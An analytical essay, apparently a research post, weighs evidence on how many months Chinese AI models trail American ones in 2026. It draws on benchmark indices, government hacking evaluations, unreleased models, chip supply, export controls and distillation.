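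Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena's voters ranked Kimi K3 above both of those models for building the visible part of websites. It also did well on a private test, which makes it less likely that its high scores came from training on public ones. *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rating of 1,543 on a set of realistic office tasks that nobody outside Artificial Analysis has seen. Only Fable 5 scored higher, at 1,574. Artificial Analysis also found that Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 to run on the Intelligence Index, but more on the office tasks.

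Kimi K3's results were not enough to say that China had caught up on general capability. Two American models still scored higher on the index most favourable to Kimi K3, the ECI put the lag at four to five months, and Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the gap had fallen from a debated six to nine months to about three to five. His estimate fits the evidence better than Fedasiuk's title does.

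Fedasiuk may have meant a more practical point. He told The Washington Post that, if the trend continued, "the race will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it". For a company choosing software, a cheaper model that is a few months behind may be as good a choice as the leading one. That can be true even if the lag is still four months. Whether the lag matters depends on what the newest models can do that the older ones can't.

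That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Import AI (2026), the estimate rests on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and covers only GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It doesn't measure a general lag, though news coverage could easily give that impression. GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that take many steps. CAISI's separate hacking estimate also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, so on these tests Z.ai's model was closer to the frontier than its six-month overall lag would suggest.

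By September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

### Bloomberg's 3 percent

The other percentages in the press come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, which put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026 and 3 percent by October. China Daily printed the October figure beside Stanford's 2.7 percent, but the two come from unrelated tests, so neither confirms the other.

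Bloomberg's figure comes from LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观察者网, gives the scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, 2.8 percent below the 83.4 of Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg's figures for May and June almost certainly come from LiveBench too, since *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* also cites Chinese models' LiveBench rankings to explain the change.

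DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, 2.3 points behind the leader. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost, because V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points, 14 percent more than the leader's 16.6. V4.1 Flash was the top Chinese model on LiveBench, but Artificial Analysis ranked some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot above it.

### Eighteen points or 93 days?

By December 2026 the gap seemed to have widened again. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. The gap between the best American and Chinese models had grown from 3 points in July to 18.

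Much of that change may come from the test, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in the meantime. Its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* shows Kimi K3 at 44, down from 57 before the revision. The company's headline scores for Moonshot's best model fell from 67 in November 2025 to 57 in July 2026 and 47 in December, even though each model was stronger than the one before it. On the revised index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3 points higher than Kimi K3.

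Because of the revision, the 18-point gap is not evidence that China fell back after July. But harder tests tend to spread the best models apart, so the revision also suggests that the 3-point gap in July made Kimi K3 look closer than it was.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, found a much shorter lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index, another index from Artificial Analysis, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model.

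Both results can be true if American models have improved quickly in recent months, which would make the gap in points large and the lag short. To gain 18 points in 93 days, the leader would have to improve by about 6 points a month. That pace is fast but plausible, since Moonshot gained 13 points in the 87 days between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 on the July version of the Intelligence Index. The two indexes also test different things, so Kimi K3.1 Pro could be relatively stronger on one of them.

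Roughly converting the Intelligence Index score into months brings the two results closer. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 3 points in July. If it kept that lead on the revised index, it would score 47, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, which gives a lag of four and a half months. The lag could differ by a month or more, because the revision may have changed Fable 5's lead. Even so, the 18-point gap probably corresponds to a lag of only three to five months.

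### Did the lag shrink in 2026?

The main estimates are listed below in order of date. The METR figures are the number of months between the Chinese model and the American models that scored closest to it.

| Date | Evaluator | Chinese model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Best at each date | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| June 2025 | METR | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Length of software tasks | 6 to 7 months |
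| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Behind on almost all |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 benchmarks | Near the frontier in mathematics, well behind in hacking |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Arena votes | 2.7 percent |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five domains | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Tests in four domains | 6 months |
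| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | Kimi K3 | Judgement | Caught up |
| July 2026 | Lambert | Kimi K3 | Judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | 3 percent |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Revised Intelligence Index | 47 points to 65 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Best open-weight model | Progress Index | 93 days |

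Comparing results from one evaluator is safer than comparing different rows, because a change of evaluator can shift the estimated lag as much as a year of progress can. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June. UK AISI's range also fell from its 2025 level, and the lag on the ECI dropped from seven months to just over four when Kimi K3 appeared. Some of CAISI's two-month drop could be due to a change in its mix of tests, since the second evaluation left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had been weak. Still, all three estimates fell, which is decent evidence that the lag shrank in 2026.

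It is less clear whether the lag will stay short. China came about this close with R1 in January 2025, but by METR's measure the lag nearly doubled within four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that this had not happened by early December, at least among models the public can use.

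## What do public test scores leave out?

The estimates so far compare only models that outsiders can use, so they leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. They measure how well a single copy of each model does its tasks, and an average score can hide a weak skill. They don't measure how many copies a country can run or whether anyone uses them.

### Unreleased models

American companies often have a better model in-house than the one they sell. The best-documented case is Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Even then, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Ordinary customers got a model of about that level on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5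 with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic offers the same model with those safeguards lifted, called Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners.

Delays like this make the published lag too short, because analysts count from the American release date. By the rough conversion in the previous section, it took four and a half months from Fable 5's release for Kimi K3.1 Pro to match it. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 on the ECI and Fable 5 at 160, so the two are about equally capable. The lag becomes eight months if we count from the day Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. That is probably too long, because the version they had in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and Moonshot's staff presumably also had Kimi K3.1 Pro for a while before its release.

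*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that holding models back is not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, Fable 5 came out about 114 days later. The delay has not grown in days, but it now covers more progress because the frontier moves faster. At the old rate of 6 ECI points a year, the frontier advanced 3.6 points in 218 days, while at the recent rate of 14 points a year, it advances 4.4 points in 114 days.

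A model that never goes on sale lengthens the forward-looking lag, because Chinese developers have further to go than public scores indicate. It doesn't change the backward-looking lag while Chinese models are below its level.

AI companies have models that they have not released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) described such models in 2025, when OpenAI had one that performed at gold-medal level in the world's top school mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not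 rule out critical hacking abilities.

By November the hidden lead seems to have been larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than the public ones. The sources are anonymous and gave no scores, so the lead can't be converted into months. But some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did that, Chinese models could catch up with every model on the market while falling further behind the American companies' internal ones.

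Outsiders know very little about unreleased Chinese models. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks of safety work, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That delay doesn't show how long Z.ai's staff had used the model before the announcement. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) mentions an unconfirmed ByteDance training run for a model with 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. Military models could exist too, and the public registry would not list them.

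Unreleased models probably make the true gap larger than public test scores show, because Chinese start-ups have less computing power to spare for models they don't sell and depend on new releases to attract users. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month to the lag. The Mythos case suggests that it can add up to three and a half months.

### Uneven skills

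When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by scaling01's count. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or handling very long texts.

A week later, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability based on two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. The other test is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 was given ten attempts at the network test.

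| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

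The agencies called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The simulated network also had no defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models were unnamed. Readers therefore cannot work out a lag from the models' release dates.

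A score of 32 against 76 does not necessarily mean a very long lag. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. A Chinese model released three months later could score far lower simply because its developer had not yet made the same jump.

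Chinese developers seem to have made it soon afterwards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in late September that GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities like those Mythos Preview had shown about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an independent estimate is similar. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of the ECI built from hacking tests and matched GLM-5.3 with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

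Kimi K3.1 Pro then improved greatly on Kimi K3. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which was four and a half months older, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. The institute concluded that the gap in hacking had "broadly held" since July, when it was four to seven months. That is a little longer than the general lag but much shorter than Kimi K3's scores suggested.

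Chinese models are closer to the frontier in some other skills. scaling01 found Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill especially useful to a company short of chips. But open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of visual and spatial reasoning listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

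Uneven skills alone would not bias the average lag, but it could be biased if developers improve most at whatever popular tests measure. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can raise its public scores by training on close imitations of the test tasks. On the benchmarks they chose, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also suggests that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than their scores imply.

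One firm's preference and a competitor's impression are weak evidence, but the longer lags on private tests support them. The AI Security Institute thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it does not tune its tests to get the most out of each one. That would make the gap look too large, but the effect is smaller. On balance, the true gap in general ability is probably somewhat larger than public scores show.

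### How many copies can a country run, and how fast?

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can work on different problems or try the same problem in different ways. A country with twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies, and faster chips let each copy do more work. scaling01 argues that this would matter a great deal in a serious race or a war. scaling01 also argues that the ECI understates America's lead because it doesn't account for running costs or the amount of text a model needs to reach an answer.

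Extra copies can partly make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent. That is about the same as a single attempt by one of the best American models. The same reasoning applies to any work that is easy to check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. It fails when a model lacks a skill altogether. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, and many more copies might not have reached it either.

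By this calculation, a country with weaker models needs more computing power to get the same results, and China has less. In July, Moonshot didn't have enough to meet demand for Kimi K3 and temporarily stopped accepting new users. American companies can also use their spare capacity for research. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data, which could help the company build its next models sooner.

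Chinese models can be much cheaper to run, but low prices do not give Chinese companies more chips. One long run on the simulated network cost the AI Security Institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The institute estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, about a seventieth of the Opus cost. Low prices can also reflect thin profits, which Chinese companies accept to win customers, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

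Because American companies can run open-weight Chinese models on American chips, Chinese models can do far more work worldwide than China's own chips would allow. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. But the Chinese government can't use capacity on American chips in a crisis, so it hardly changes the comparison between the two countries. The true gap is larger than the lags in months, because none of them include each country's capacity to run models.

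### Who uses the models?

Chinese models look much stronger by use than by test scores. In mid-July 2026, they held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Gordon reports that Chinese models accounted for 57 percent of the tokens American firms used there in one week that month.

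Several well-known American companies have adopted Chinese models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the programming start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". In early 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1 was famous, but Cloutier and colleagues believe nobody used it for economically valuable work.

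Chinese models appeal to users mainly because they are cheaper, and most office work does not need the smartest model available. A million tokens of output costs $50 from Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 57 percent figure overstates China's share of the American market. OpenRouter mostly serves developers who like to switch between models, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also gives cheap text the same weight as expensive text. If all the Chinese tokens had cost as much as GLM-5.2's and all the others as much as Fable 5's, Chinese models would have received about a tenth of the spending. The real share was probably higher, since many American models cost less than Fable 5, but customers still pay far more for the American ones. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $106 million. Cloutier and colleagues estimate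 that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue in the 15 months to August 2026.

Adoption narrows the practical gap without making the models any more capable. A country could get more economic benefit from cheap models in every factory than from a slightly better one that few firms can afford. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China can benefit this way because open models allow low-cost use of AI in factories, logistics and robotics. Cheap models are much less of a substitute in work that requires the best model, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does or solving a research problem first.

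Politics could increase or reduce the adoption of Chinese models. Congress is investigating their use by companies such as Airbnb, which says it uses only a limited number and runs them through American providers. Abroad, American policy has helped Chinese developers. In June US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Fable and Mythos, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 days later. Z.ai is now courting governments that want a model they can run on their own machines, where no foreign government could switch it off.

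## How much do chip shortages hold China back?

Chinese developers have far fewer AI chips than their American competitors. Chan blames much of the lag on that shortage, which the US government has been trying to worsen since 2022. How much the shortage matters depends on how developers use their chips.

### How compute becomes capability

Before training a large model, researchers test ideas, such as a new way of filtering the training text, on small ones. A team with more chips can test more ideas in the same time. It can also use bigger test models, whose results are a better guide to how the final model will perform.

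In the main training run, the model reads trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the next one. A standard approximation for the arithmetic involved is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. For example, 100 billion such parameters and 20 trillion tokens take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, would finish in 17 days. The big Chinese developers can probably manage a run of that size. The other stages use up chips month after month.

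One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the compute is used to generate the attempts, which is the same work as answering customers. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as the model writes, so a chip with slow memory is bad at this even if its arithmetic is fast.

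Serving users takes up chips that could be used for research, but it also brings in revenue to buy more. When Moonshot turned away new users in July, it presumably lost money that could have gone into its next model.

### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that peak speed alone is an incomplete measure, partly for the reason above.

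Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips, but they are weaker on average.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5 percent, at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates made up about a third of China's compute. Including them raises the share to about 8 percent, which narrows the gap between the two estimates. Neither estimate counts chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners abroad.

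China's largest data centres are also much smaller than those in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch projects that the Huawei site will reach 141,000 by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Given these figures, it is surprising that China's models are only months behind. Epoch AI found that the compute of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in compute equals a little over two years of growth.

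Part of the explanation is that no single developer has all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. China could therefore narrow the gap by pooling its chips, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says Beijing will probably do. The division of chips among companies can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI still had at least five times as much compute as DeepSeek. Followers also need less compute than leaders because they can skip the leaders' failed experiments, and some train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

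### How good are Chinese chips?

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and each company's hardware specifications.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Four-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
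| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 8 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC's best process) | 224 million (Rubin, made by TSMC) |

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be 1 to 2 percent of America's.

The difference in transistors comes from lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. In April, Chan called this factory capacity China's main near-term bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, 60,000 silicon wafers a month in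 2026, and says 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors a month.

Memory is probably the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Epoch estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which suits reading a user's prompt better than writing the answer. The rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies smuggled in or bought before US controls on it took effect in December 2024. They had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch expects to run out this year.

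If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but even in Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its newest system connects 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. This works well only if the software keeps most of the communication between nearby chips, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

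Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, so other developers may have to wait.

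### Export controls and the ways round them

During Donald Trump's first term, the United States stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until a new rule in October 2023 restricted those sales too. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s.

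Nvidia's next chip for China was the much weaker H20. The second Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 but reversed the decision after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, according to City Journal.

The H200, from March 2024, is the best Nvidia chip that Washington is known to have approved for China. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists it as the most advanced one allowed as of 8 December 2025, when the newer B30A was still banned. The H200 is far from obsolete; the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters at the time relied mainly on chips of its generation.

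CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Hart reports that by September 2026 Chinese companies were avoiding American chips even where sales were licensed. Beijing has pressed them to buy domestic ones.

Smuggling has been a large source of better chips. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer some support. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

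Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. A US rule meant to end this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre to have a licence if the centre provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with more compute than about 750 H100s. The training run described earlier would take more than seven months on 750 H100s.

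### The delays reported in November 2026

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The story, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relied on anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas compute, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

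The rule was only a week old, so it can't explain much of Z.ai's delay so far. One source partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which had not happened. Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that Z.ai says can match models three or four times its size.

Other companies have publicly given similar warnings. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). A publicly traded company has little reason to invent bad news about its own growth, although export controls are a convenient excuse for a late product.

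The claim that China may fall up to nine months behind comes from the headline of Ahmed's article in Tom's Hardware, published the day after the Reuters story. The headline lists export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the reasons.

Slower releases could plausibly produce such a lag, since a developer's lag keeps growing until its next release:

average lag = lag at launch + half the time between releases

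If a developer releases a model every twelve months instead of every six, its average lag grows by three months, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. Adding that to the six months that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 gives nine, though Ahmed's figure may have a different origin. The increase would be smaller for China as a whole unless all the leading developers slowed down together. A nine-month lag would be well within the range that Epoch has measured since 2023.

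### Are export controls the main cause?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute limits every stage of development and that China can't make enough chips of its own. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of the B30A. If export policy can change the ratio that much, it could well change how far China lags in AI.

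On this view, the lag is short because of years of leaks in the controls. Chinese companies legally bought H800s until late 2023, and developers kept using earlier generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. If H800s last as long, the controls would have their full effect only from about 2027, when the HBM stockpile and the rented chips also run out.

Critics reply that the controls pushed Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently and to build their own supply chain. Chan describes several of the methods they use. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, DeepSeek and Moonshot have developed ways of handling long texts with less compute, and quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so the model needs less memory. These methods make a chip shortage less damaging, but they can't give China a lasting lead because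 American developers can copy them once they are published. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chipmakers have since taken a large share. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

Chinese companies also have less money. Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without export controls, they could buy better chips, but still far fewer than American firms. China's lag also shrank in 2026 while America's share of new compute was rising. That is hard to explain if chip shortages are the main cause of the lag, unless Chinese firms made up the difference by renting chips abroad. The controls probably lengthen the lag, but the evidence doesn't show that they are its main cause.

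Chip shortages may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit how good its models are. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025 while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. Chinese models didn't catch up that year, but the United States has kept its lead in compute.

The November rule is the best test so far of whether controls are the main cause of the lag. If they are, the lag should grow in 2027, and companies that relied on rented Nvidia chips should slow down more than those using Ascend. Comparing companies matters because American defences against distillation tightened at about the same time and could also lengthen the lag. A compute shortage should also hurt most in skills that take a lot of reinforcement learning, such as long programming tasks.

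The controls would also seem less likely to be the main cause of the lag if a Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips came within four or five months of the frontier, or if the lag stayed the same even after Chinese companies bought H200s in large numbers.

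## How much does China's progress depend on American models?

The United States gets about seven times as much compute as China, yet its public models lead by only a few months. One reason may be that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

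### How a model learns from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. In the simplest version, the student learns to predict these answers token by token, the same way it learned to predict text from the internet.

Developers especially want the teacher model's reasoning, because an answer alone teaches the student model little about how to reach it. A step-by-step solution to a math problem gives the student a method to try on other problems. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria during reinforcement learning, and some developers have it write the practice tasks too.

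DeepSeek has distilled its own R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
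| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where random guessing gets about 25 percent. Distillation works well for narrow skills and badly for broad knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to be worse than their full-size versions at recalling facts.

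Distillation is also only one stage of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay whose author distils models at the American company Zyphra, describes the data as mostly a "cold start" that gets the student model to the point where it sometimes succeeds at a hard task. The big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check. For that, the student has to make its own attempts on its developer's own chips.

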